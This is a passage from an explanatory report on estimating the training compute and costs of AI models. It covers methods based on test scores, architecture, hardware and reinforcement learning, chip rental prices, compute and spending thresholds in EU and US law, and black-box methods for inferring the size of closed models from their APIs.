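score = 1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 25)))

where x is the power of ten of the compute, so that x is 25 for 10^25 FLOP. A model that scores 75% corresponds to x = 25.55, or about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Near the middle of the curve the estimate is stable, and a rise from 50% to 52% adds only 10% to it. Near the top, a rise from 95% to 97% adds 84%. A test that strong models have nearly mastered therefore says little about their compute. Beam scores about 97% on the 2026 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, and two points of luck there could nearly double the estimate.

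Better algorithms cause a more basic problem, because a newer model can reach the same score with less compute than the models used to fit the curve. Reflection AI measures this effect in its own research. It fits a curve of prediction error against compute to a set of baseline models, then trains a model with a changed recipe. It uses the curve to estimate how much compute the baseline recipe would have needed to reach the same error, and divides that by the compute the new model actually used. A result of 2 means the new recipe is twice as efficient, so an outsider who applied the old curve to the new model would estimate twice the true compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting its curves only to models of similar efficiency. For leading models of 2024, it used models at least about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This helps only if the estimator can guess how efficient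 the secret model is.

Distillation has a similar effect. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, while using 3% of BERT's training compute. A curve fitted to models trained without a teacher would put DistilBERT's compute close to BERT's. That estimate would be too high for the European total, since the Commission leaves out the teacher's training.

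Training a model to reason before it answers can also raise its scores with little extra compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 by training GPT-4o further, using less than 10% of the original training compute. On the invented curve, the same rise in score would correspond to a more than fourfold increase in compute.

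All three effects push the estimate above the true figure. If an estimate based on test scores is well below a threshold, that is therefore fairly good evidence that the true figure is below it too, but an estimate above the threshold may only mean that the developer trained its model efficiently. A company that did poor work, or whose model is unusually weak on the tests chosen, could have used more compute than its scores suggest.

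### Choosing a method for the worked case

| Method | Facts needed | When it is the best available | Main cause of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chip-hours, type of chip, number format, utilisation | The estimator has chip logs, or the only published figure is a chip-hour total | The utilisation assumed |
| Architecture | Active parameters, tokens processed | Size and token count are known, including before a run starts | Wrong parameter or token count, long sequences |
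| Test scores | Scores on several tests, and similar models with known compute | Neither hardware nor size is public | Better algorithms, distillation, reasoning training |

Experts disagree about which direct method to prefer. Epoch AI counts operations whenever it has enough information, because a hardware estimate usually involves a guess about utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators because it is simple, captures compute from any training technique, and requires the company to reveal less about its model and data. The disagreement is mostly about who is making the estimate. Epoch AI works from public documents, which rarely give utilisation, whereas a regulator can ask a company for it. But a chip log records all the work on those chips, so someone still has to separate the operations that the law counts from those it leaves out. The architecture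 method makes that easier, because the estimator can work out each stage of training separately.

The developer in the worked case knows its model's size and its token count, so it should start with the architecture method. Its model is dense, so all 70 billion parameters count:

6 × 70 billion × 20 trillion = 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP

This is 84% of the European threshold, which leaves 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP for everything else that counts toward it, including the synthetic data the developer bought. The developer could have made the same calculation months earlier from its training plan.

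Because the estimate is so close to the threshold, the developer should check how long its sequences are. If the model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, the fuller formula adds about 4% for sequences averaging 2,000 tokens, which the developer can reasonably ignore. For sequences averaging 32,000 tokens, it adds 60% and raises the estimate to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, well over the threshold. The rest of the worked case assumes short sequences and uses 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

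The developer can then compare this figure with its chip logs. An H100 at 35% utilisation performs about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP an hour with 16-bit numbers, so the run should have taken about 6.7 million chip-hours, or four weeks on 10,000 chips. If the logs record twice that, the developer should find out why before it reports anything. Utilisation may have been lower than assumed, or the estimate may have left out a stage of training.

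### Reinforcement learning

Most leading models now go through a reinforcement learning stage, which the worked case lacks and which outsiders find the hardest part of training to estimate. In this stage, the model attempts many tasks, such as fixing a piece of software. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the developer trains the model to make the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Developers have to keep generating new attempts because the model changes as it trains, and old attempts no longer reflect what it would do.

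The architecture method still works if the two kinds of computation are kept apart. Generating attempts needs only forward passes, at two operations per active parameter for each token, and training on them needs the usual six:

C ≈ 2 × P × G + 6 × P × T

G is the number of tokens the model processes while making its attempts, and T is the number it trains on. Suppose a dense model with 70 billion parameters makes ten million attempts of 20,000 tokens each. Generating them takes 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP. Training on all of them takes another 8.4 × 10^22, so generation is a quarter of the total. If the developer trains on only one attempt in ten, generation is 77% of the total. The discarded attempts would seem to count under the European rules, for the same reason that discarded synthetic samples do.

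Generation takes up most of the chip time even when it is a small part of the arithmetic. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which generation took roughly 70%, 85% and over 90% of the time for each training step. The chips do much less arithmetic per second during generation than during training, because a model writes one token at a time and the chips spend most of that time waiting for data from memory. If generation takes 80% of the time but only a quarter of the operations, the chips do about twelve times as many operations per second during training as during generation, so an estimate needs a separate utilisation figure for each.

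Small developers see the same pattern. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) describes adapting existing models to Cantonese. The main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 chip-hours, or 2,472 including failed attempts, while all the other training took 327. Under the Commission's rules, a developer could probably leave out failed runs that contributed nothing to the final model, so an outsider who knew only the larger figure would overestimate the compute that counts.

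Reasonable estimates of the compute used to train Beam can differ widely. Reflection AI ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for about four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million of the main run. Between 3.9 and 5.4 chips generated attempts for each chip that trained on them. If an outsider assumed the main run's 18% utilisation throughout, the hardware method would give about 10^25 FLOP for this stage alone, enough to reach the European threshold.

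An outsider could instead start from the number of attempts, which Reflection AI puts at more than 100 million, and guess their length. If each attempt had 50,000 tokens and training used all of them, the total would be about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the hardware estimate. Some omitted work would raise this figure. Beam often had to reread its earlier steps after an update to its parameters, for much of the run it read more new input than it wrote, and a separate model judged many of the attempts. But the utilisation assumed in the hardware estimate is probably the larger source of error, because chips are idle much of the time when they generate text and Reflection AI's utilisation figures cover only earlier stages of training. Only Reflection AI has the numbers needed to determine whether Beam's total is over 10^25 FLOP.

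Published estimates for the same model can differ widely too. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek's R1-Zero at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the compute for the main run, while Epoch AI put it at 20%. The lower figure appears to compare chip-hours, which are proportional to operations only if utilisation is the same in both stages.

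This uncertainty mattered less when reinforcement learning was a small addition to the main run. In 2025 Epoch AI wrote that the compute spent on reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for the main run, and that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. A developer can avoid most of the problem by logging, from the start, how many tokens its model reads and writes while generating attempts and how many it trains on. An outsider has to ask for those counts, because an estimate from chip-hours alone is uncertain by a factor of ten.

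## Estimating the cost of a training run from market prices

The cost of a training run is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price of a chip-hour. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the 6.7 million H100-hours in the worked case cost about $17 million. The European threshold counts operations, so a developer can tell whether a model crosses it without knowing the cost. But lawmakers in California and New York have written the cost of computing into bills, and anyone who knows only how much a developer spent needs the price of chip time to estimate the number of operations.

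### Renting, owning and buying the chips

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, compare three approaches. The simplest uses cloud rental prices:

cost = price per chip-hour × chip-hours

Public list prices are a poor guide to what large customers pay. When Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes, they found that prices were negotiable and could be much lower than list prices. They therefore use the rate for a three-year commitment by default, even for short runs.

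An outsider who doesn't know the chip-hours can start from the operations instead, as Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, do:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

In the worked case, an assumed utilisation of 15–35% for the main run and an assumed price of $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour give a cost of $10–47 million. The developer can narrow this range a great deal by reading the chip-hours from its own logs.

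Many large developers own their chips or have private deals with cloud companies, so rental prices tend to overstate what they pay. For these developers Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised cost, the part of a machine's purchase price assigned to the time it was used for one project. They start with the price of a chip and add its share of the server (multiplying by about 1.64) and of the network that joins the servers (multiplying by about 1.23). They then reduce the result for the chip's age and charge the run for the value the chips lose while it lasts:

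start value = purchase price ÷ 10^(0.14 × age in years)

amortised cost = start value × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The 0.14 reflects that newer chips offer about 38% more calculation per dollar each year, so an existing chip loses about 28% of its value in a year. The 0.32 is the same rate converted for a short run (0.14 times the natural logarithm of 10), and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

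Suppose the developer in the worked case paid $50,000 for each H100, including its share of the server and network, and began training a year after the chips became available. Each chip is then worth about $36,200 at the start, and the run uses up about $9 million of the chips' value. Electricity adds about $0.9 million at an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. This figure uses Epoch AI's assumptions from its estimate for xAI's Grok 4: an H100 draws 700 watts at full power, other equipment roughly doubles this, cooling and power losses add 20%, and the average draw is three quarters of the maximum. That makes about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, or 8.6 million kilowatt-hours for the run. The total cost is about $10 million, compared with $17 million for renting.

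Cottier and colleagues found a similar gap, with estimates from cloud prices averaging about twice the amortised cost. Part of the difference is the cloud company's profit, and part is the expense of data-centre buildings, maintenance and staff, which their amortised figure leaves out.

Buying the chips outright costs far more than either. Cottier and colleagues estimate the amortised hardware and energy cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $40 million and the cost of acquiring the hardware at $800 million. The owner can use the chips for other work after the run, so the larger figure is a poor measure of what the model cost. It is a better measure of how much money a company needs before it can train such a model.

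The amortised figures are rough. For models trained on Nvidia chips, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range from 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, mostly because outsiders have to guess the chip-hours and the price of the chips. Estimates for Google's models are less certain because Google designs its own chips and has never sold them, so Cottier and colleagues had to infer a cost of about $5,000 per chip from Nvidia's manufacturing costs and the prices of comparable chips. Raising the depreciation rate from 0.14 to 0.18 increased their estimates by only 10% on average, because faster depreciation lowers the value of the chips at the start of a run but increases the share of that value the run uses up.

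### From one run to a whole project

Both methods cover only the final training run. The third approach adds the compute for experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, and the pay of research staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate, from little evidence, that total compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. The developers of Meta's OPT-175B put their total compute at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, an openly documented model, the smaller versions took about 63% of the project's compute.

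"The rising costs of training frontier AI models" estimates staff costs by multiplying the number of contributors listed on each model's paper by a guess at the share of time each person gave, the length of the project and typical pay, with a median of $330,000 a year. It does this for only four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Staff made up 29–49% of the total cost, including equity. Gemini Ultra had the highest share, partly because its paper lists 941 contributors and partly because Google's own chips are cheap for it to use.

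In the worked case, multiplying the amortised $10 million by 2.2 gives $22 million. If staff account for 29–49% of the total, the project cost comes to between $31 million and $43 million. This excludes the synthetic data, because Cottier and colleagues do not include the cost of acquiring data. The developer's API bill of $21 million is larger than the cost of its training run by either method.

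People can easily mistake the cost of DeepSeek-V3's training run for the cost of the whole project. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released this mixture-of-experts model in December 2024. Its technical report gives 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. This figure is sound for the run itself. The model has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That fits the reported hours if the chips ran at about a third of the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers.

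DeepSeek's report also states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Many readers overlooked this when the company's R1 model became famous in January 2025, and compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending in a year. Those billions paid for chips, staff, experiments and serving customers, while the $6 million was what it would have cost to rent the chips for one run. If DeepSeek's experiments followed the pattern that Cottier and colleagues assume, compute for the whole project would have cost between $7 million and $22 million at the same rental price, excluding staff.

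The true multiple may be higher. Denain and Wu compared companies' total spending on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs for the models they released. Final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent in 2024. They took 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Applied to DeepSeek-V3, these percentages would imply between $25 million and $58 million of research compute for a $5.6 million final run. But they cover all of a company's research, some of which supports later models or none, so an estimator can't use them to work out what a particular model cost. Denain and Wu also point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending.

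Company accounts do not show the cost of training a single model either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports, from the company's filing to sell shares to the public, that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. It estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of its models. But Anthropic runs its chips as a single pool shared by all its work and does not disclose how it divides them.

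### How fast the cost has grown

Cottier and colleagues studied 41 models, each of which was among the ten that had used the most training compute when it was released. The amortised cost of training such models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% range of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates from cloud prices grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5 times a year, so the choice of method affects the estimated cost of a single model much more than the trend. GPT-4 was the most expensive model in the study, followed by Gemini Ultra at $30 million. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

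Epoch AI later put the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at $490 million. It estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours, though it had to infer this from xAI's vague public statements. Unlike in the 2024 study, the total was the same whether the chips were rented or owned. A likely reason is that H100 rents had by then fallen close to the cost of ownership.

*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts Epoch AI's cost estimates up to July 2026 and finds that the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive run has grown roughly tenfold since GPT-4. That would put it at about $400 million, while growth of 2.4 times a year would have brought it to about $740 million. Growth may have slowed, or the costliest recent models may be missing, since the data cover only models with enough public information for an estimate. Anthropic's spending on everything except serving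 customers in the first half of 2026 would have paid for about a dozen runs the size of Grok 4's, so it could have afforded a billion-dollar run.

Compute has grown faster than cost. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the training compute of the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The compute and cost figures cover different periods and models, but much of the gap comes from newer chips, which perform more operations per dollar. A model that takes 10^26 FLOP therefore becomes cheaper to train with each generation of chips, so a fixed threshold in operations corresponds to fewer dollars over time.

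### What an H100 costs to rent

The hourly price of a given chip can also rise. For the run that trained Grok 4, Epoch AI assumed an H100 price of $1.90–2.20 an hour. The Russian technology site iXBT, citing data from the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, reported in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) that the price was still just under $2 in January 2026 but approaching $3 by August. The price of Nvidia's newer B200 rose more modestly over the same months, from just under $5 to about $5.50–5.80.

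Another data firm, Ornn, found that the rental price of the H100 had risen 35% since January and that of the B200 120%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which relies on an analysis by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Even the A100, a chip from 2020, cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The two firms' figures are reasonably close for the H100 but not for the B200, perhaps because they track different kinds of rental.

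Press accounts of such data can be misleading. Another iXBT report, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), puts the H100's rise at 54%, based on the same Ornn data. That number appears to be the gap between the actual price and what the price would have been if the chip had lost value steadily over six years. An estimator who took it for the year's increase would overstate the current rent by 14%. The report also describes H100 and B200 rents falling about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, before demand recovered.

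The terms of the rental matter as much as the date. Nebius, a cloud company, raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour on 1 October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. On-demand customers can leave whenever they like and pay more for the privilege. At the other end, a Chinese provider quoted 14.58 yuan an hour, about $2, on a five-year lease, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*. These prices give very different costs for the run in the worked case:

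| Basis for the price | H100 price per hour | Cost of 6.7 million chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, January 2026 | About $2 | $13 million |
| Five-year lease in China | About $2 | $13 million |
| Assumption in the worked case | $2.50 | $17 million |
| Silicon Data, August 2026 | Close to $3 | $20 million |
| Nebius on demand, from October 2026 | $4.50 | $30 million |

A run of four weeks on 10,000 chips is too large for ordinary on-demand rental, so the last row is an upper limit. Applying Ornn's 35% increase to a January price of just under $2 per chip-hour gives a little over $2.60, so $2.60–3.00 is a fair estimate for late 2026. At that price, the run would cost about $17–20 million.

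### The same run at two dates

A change in the rental price of GPUs changes a run's estimated cost but not the number of operations. The run in the worked case takes 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP whether an H100 rents for $2 or $3 an hour, but its estimated cost is 50% higher at $3, the later price. DeepSeek-V3 would cost about $8.4 million at $3 an hour, with no change in the size of the model. Comparisons of the costs of two runs should therefore use one price for both or give the date of each price.

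The error is more serious when an estimator uses spending to estimate compute. Suppose a regulator learns that the developer spent $17 million on rented H100s. At the $2.50 the developer paid, that bought 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate falls to 7 × 10^24 if the regulator assumes $3, and rises to about 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the European threshold, if it assumes $2. The regulator needs the price in the developer's contract or, failing that, the market price when the developer signed it. A company that reserved chips in January at a fixed rate still pays that rate in August, even if the index has changed.

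Rising rents also make amortised estimates less reliable. The formula assumes that a chip loses about 28% of its value each year, but an H100 rented for more in October 2026 than in January. If the market value of old chips has followed their rents, the formula now understates the hardware value that a run uses up. The chip lifetime that a company chooses for its accounts can make as large a difference. The assumed $50,000 per chip comes to about $0.95 an hour when spread evenly over six years and $1.90 over three, and companies have disagreed about which lifetime is right.

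### The price in the law

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, specified which compute prices to use and from what date. Its main test covered a model that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", as the developer reasonably assessed them (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). According to the law firm Pillsbury, a model made by fine-tuning a covered one had a separate threshold of $10 million, based on prices at the start of fine-tuning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *SB 1047 Is Weakened* records that an earlier draft used prices "at the time of training", which is ambiguous for a run that lasts months while prices change.

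With market prices, the estimate for a given run is the same whether the company owns its chips or rents them, and whether or not it gets a discount from a cloud company that is also an investor. Fixing the price date at the start of training also lets the developer calculate the cost before the run.

The result still depends on market prices. A run slightly over 10^26 FLOP on H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 35% of the chips' peak speed for that format, needs about 40 million chip-hours. At the January 2026 price of about $2, it would have cost $80 million and the law would not have covered it. At $3, the same model would have cost $120 million and been covered. The developer also decides which rentals to include in the "average market prices", and the table above shows how much room this leaves to choose a favourable price.

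The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It valued compute at the published market price of cloud computing, as the developer reasonably assessed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, called this "as clear and generous as one could hope". It may be less generous than that, since published prices are often higher than the prices large customers negotiate.

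Both states' laws now use annual revenue instead of a cost test, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). Companies already report revenue, and auditors can check it, but it doesn't show how much a company spent on a particular model.

Federal proposals have reintroduced spending thresholds in a different form. The July 2026 text of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would cover a "large frontier developer" that had trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. A higher tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The bill counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how the company accounts for them. Representative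 Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised version, so these details may change.

Under that definition, buying chips could count for much more than using them. A developer that bought 10,000 H100s at the assumed $50,000 each would have paid $500 million, half the lower tier's threshold, even if a four-week training run used up only $9 million of the chips' value. The July text counts only spending "attributable to" AI development, so a company that also used the chips to serve customers would have to divide the price between the two uses. The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds, but not lower them, after considering inflation and changes in the cost of training.

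Anthropic's proposal would likewise look at a company's yearly spending on AI research instead of the cost of any one model. Anthropic has since shared a draft bill based on the proposal with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). If Congress adopts such a test, a developer will be able to take most of the figure from its accounts, and only outsiders estimating the spending will need the price of an H100.

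## Estimating the compute behind closed-API queries from token counts

The developer in the worked case knows the size of its own model, so it could estimate the compute for its training run with one multiplication. Estimating the compute for the 3 trillion tokens it bought takes the same kind of multiplication, but the provider keeps the size of its model secret. The training run is 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP below the European threshold. Whether the purchased tokens bring the total above the threshold depends mostly on the size of the provider's model.

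### What the customer knows

An API bill gives the token counts but not the model's size or hardware. Of the missing facts, only the number of active parameters greatly affects the number of operations. The chips and the number of requests the provider batches together mainly affect how long the work takes and what it costs.

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a paper from Epoch AI, explains the difference with a simple case: a dense model running on one chip and answering short requests. To write the next token for every request in a batch, the chip has to read all the parameters from memory once, but it has to do the arithmetic separately for each request. The time this takes is the longer of two times:

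reading time = bytes per parameter × P ÷ memory speed

arithmetic time = 2 × P × B ÷ peak speed

On an H100 with 16-bit numbers and a memory speed of about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, the arithmetic takes as long as reading the parameters from memory when a batch has about 295 requests. With only 30 requests, the chip spends most of its time waiting for parameters, and each token takes about ten times as much chip time as in a batch of 295. The number of operations per token is the same in both cases, so a customer can estimate compute from its token count without knowing the provider's chips or batch sizes. An estimate from chip time would depend on both.

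### Two operations per parameter for each token

The formula for query compute is the forward-pass part of the formula for a training run:

C ≈ 2 × P × (I + O)

P is now the number of active parameters, I is the number of tokens the customer sent and O is the number it received.

This formula counts input and output tokens equally, although the API in the worked case charges five times as much for output. Output costs more because it takes more chip time. A model reads all the tokens of a request at once but writes its reply one token at a time, as it does in reinforcement learning. Weighting the tokens by price would count the 1 trillion output tokens as 5 trillion input tokens and make the total 2.3 times too high.

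### Corrections to the token count

Four features of modern APIs can make the simple formula wrong. They don't all push the estimate in the same direction.

The formula overestimates compute when some of the input is cached, meaning the provider has already processed and stored it. This matters most for AI agents, which resend the whole conversation at every step. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation at each of 50 steps sends about 2.6 million input tokens in total, but the conversation contains only 100,000. With perfect caching, the model processes each of those 100,000 tokens once, so an estimate from the raw count would be about 25 times too high. Providers usually charge less for cached tokens and list them separately, so the customer can subtract them. In the worked case, the developer paid full price for all 2 trillion input tokens, which suggests that none were cached.

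Hidden reasoning can instead make the estimate too low if the developer counts only the text it receives. Many models reason at length before they answer, and the provider may hide this reasoning or show only a summary. Providers generally bill the hidden tokens as output, so a developer should count the tokens on its bill rather than those in its saved dataset. If the visible answers in the worked case made up only 300 billion of the 1 trillion tokens billed, a count of the saved text would leave out 700 billion tokens that the provider's machines generated.

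Long contexts add work here as they do in training. The number of operations per token is closer to

2P + 4 × layers × width × earlier tokens

This formula has the same form as the fuller formula for a training run, with 4 in place of 12 because there is no backward pass. For an assumed model with 200 billion active parameters, 100 layers and a width of 12,000, the extra term adds 12% if each token has an average of 10,000 earlier tokens to compare with, and 120% if it has 100,000. Caching does not remove this work, because the model still compares each new token with the stored ones.

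Speculative decoding speeds up text generation. A small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps those before the first mistake. The large model therefore processes some tokens that never reach the customer. If it checks four guesses at a time, accepts two on average and adds one token of its own, it processes five tokens for every three it delivers. The customer can't see how often the guesses fail. The Commission's annex does not appear to address rejected guesses, so a cautious developer would count them.

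The table applies these corrections one at a time to the worked case, assuming 200 billion active parameters.

| Assumption | Compute for 3 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Simple formula | 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Half the input came from a cache | 8 × 10^23 |
| 10,000 earlier tokens on average | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 100,000 earlier tokens on average | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Five tokens processed for every three delivered | 1.5 × 10^24 |

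The corrections change the estimate by less than half, except for very long contexts. The developer can calculate most of them from its records of what it sent. The number of active parameters is a larger problem.

### Inferring size from speed and price

Erdil's full model calculates how cheaply and how fast a provider could run a language model of known size. Outsiders can reverse the calculation to estimate a language model's size from its listed speed and price. Erdil compared a version of the model with real offers for two of Meta's open models. Fireworks, a company that hosts such models, ran Llama 3 8B at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens, and Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens per second for 90 cents. In both cases the speed was within a factor of two of the calculated maximum, and the price appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips.

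That is a good match for predicting speed, but a twofold gap in speed leads to a much larger gap in estimated size. A provider can split a model across more chips so that each has fewer parameters to read, but the chips then spend more time exchanging results, which limits how fast the model can run. In Erdil's equations, the shortest possible time per token grows roughly with the cube root of the number of parameters, so a model eight times as large needs only about twice as long. An outsider who assumes a provider is running its model at top speed, when it is running at half that, would overestimate the model's size about eightfold.

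Price is a better guide, because the arithmetic per token is proportional to the model's size. But in Erdil's simple model, running an AI model at its maximum speed costs about three times as much per token as running it as cheaply as possible. The research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *DeepSeek Debrief* that a provider can reach almost any price per token for a given model by changing its speed, its response delay and the length of text it accepts. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, says estimates from speed and price are uncertain by a factor of two or more, because they depend on hardware, batching and software that outsiders can't see.

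### Inferring size from rare facts

Li's alternative, first published in April 2026, is to measure how much factual knowledge a model stores. A model has to store an obscure fact, such as the founding year of a small museum, in its parameters because it can't deduce it. Models with more parameters should therefore store more such facts.

Li assembled 1,400 questions in seven grades of difficulty and kept 1,311 after removing ambiguous ones. The easiest ask about things that even a model with half a billion parameters knows. Many of the hardest ask for the speciality of a little-known computer scientist and the name of something that person worked on. Li put the questions to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters and fitted a line:

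score = 15.9 × log10(number of parameters) + constant

Each tenfold increase in model size adds about 16 percentage points to the score, so we can use a closed model's score to estimate its size. A score five points higher roughly doubles the estimate.

To measure the error, Li left out each open model in turn, refitted the line without it and estimated its size from its score. The median error was a factor of 1.48, with 72% of estimates within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. Li gives a 90% interval of a factor of 3.2 in either direction. In the worst cases, the method estimated Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at seven times its true size and Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, at about 18 billion.

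This method avoids one weakness of estimating compute from ordinary test scores, which rise over time as algorithms improve. Li found that, for models of a given size, monthly gains were about two points on GPQA Diamond but only about a tenth of a point on the rare-fact questions, too little to distinguish from zero.

Estimating size from scores has a different weakness: a model scores zero on any question it declines to answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, but at the fifth difficulty level Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused only 15%. On the fitted line, the gap in scores corresponds to a more than twentyfold difference in size, which is implausible. Li therefore treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds.

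The results also depend on how the researcher scores wrong answers. The first version of Li's paper subtracted points for them. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in the LessWrong post *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, found that the scoring in Li's code did not match the paper's description, and that the estimates for leading models were sensitive to the size of the penalty. Their corrections lowered the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version drops the penalty and gives 5.3 trillion, with a range of 1.7 to 17.1 trillion, which just excludes the corrected figure. Only two of the open models used for the fit are much larger than the rest, at about 1 trillion and 1.6 trillion parameters, so the estimates for the largest closed models are extrapolations.

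### Inferring size from famous texts

*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well a model has memorised texts that appear many times in nearly every model's training data. The method prompts the model with fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 works, including *Hamlet*, the Bible and the US Constitution, and has it predict the next word. It also uses four obscure recent texts to measure how well the model predicts words it has not memorised. Testing one model takes about 123,000 short prompts, or a few million tokens of input, which a customer with a $21 million API bill could easily afford.

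Nikolić compresses the results into a single number for each model and fits a curve to 19 dense open models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. When Nikolić left each model out of the fit in turn, the curve estimated its size to within a factor of two. A second test compares an unknown model with each known one to see whether it remembers the texts significantly better. The final lower bound is either half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest known model that the unknown one beats in the second test, whichever is higher.

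The method works less well for mixture-of-experts models. In Nikolić's tests on 16 open ones, the lower bound was always correct but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. For Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro, which has a trillion parameters, the bound was 111 billion. This is partly because the largest dense model available for comparison has 405 billion parameters, so the second test can't give a bound above that. The method also requires a model that can answer without reasoning first, which excluded OpenAI's o-series and Google's Gemini Pro.

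Li's and Nikolić's methods give very different figures for some closed models. Li estimates that GPT-4.1 has about 2.2 trillion parameters, while Nikolić's curve gives 122 billion, with a lower bound of 111 billion. Li's estimate is consistent with that bound, but neither number is much help to a developer that needs to know GPT-4.1's size. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 are closer, with about 1.6 trillion from Li and 866 billion from Nikolić's curve, which is halved to give a lower bound of 433 billion.

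### Inferring size from response times

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method called NightVision. It needs an API that returns the probability the model gave to each token it wrote. Some closed APIs still return this, although providers have removed more revealing features after earlier attacks.

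NightVision first estimates the model's width. A model calculates its scores for all possible next tokens from a list of numbers as long as its width, so a table of scores for the same set of tokens after many different prompts can contain only about that many independent patterns. Counting the patterns gives the width. The API returns only the probability of the token the model picked, so Ellis and colleagues use prompts that mix emoji, Braille and mathematical symbols to make the model's next token almost random. They repeat each prompt until the same set of tokens has appeared after all of them.

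They then measure how long the model takes to begin its reply to prompts of different lengths. The delay depends on the model's width, its number of layers and the length of the prompt. Since they already know the width, they can estimate the number of layers, and then use both to estimate the number of parameters.

Ellis and colleagues tested this on 32 open models. The estimated width was off by 23% on average. For models with more than three billion parameters, the average error was about 53% for both the number of layers and the number of parameters. For models with billions of parameters, the method needs more than 2 × 10^11 tokens, which would cost between $600,000 and $3 million at the prices in the worked case, depending on the mix of input and output. A busy commercial service also adds its own delays, which would make the timing less reliable than on a model that the researchers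 run themselves.

| Method | Evidence used | Tested on | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, run backwards | Speed and price | Two sizes of Llama 3 | Twofold or more |
| Li | Answers about rare facts | 93 open models | Median 1.48 times, 90% interval 3.2 times either way |
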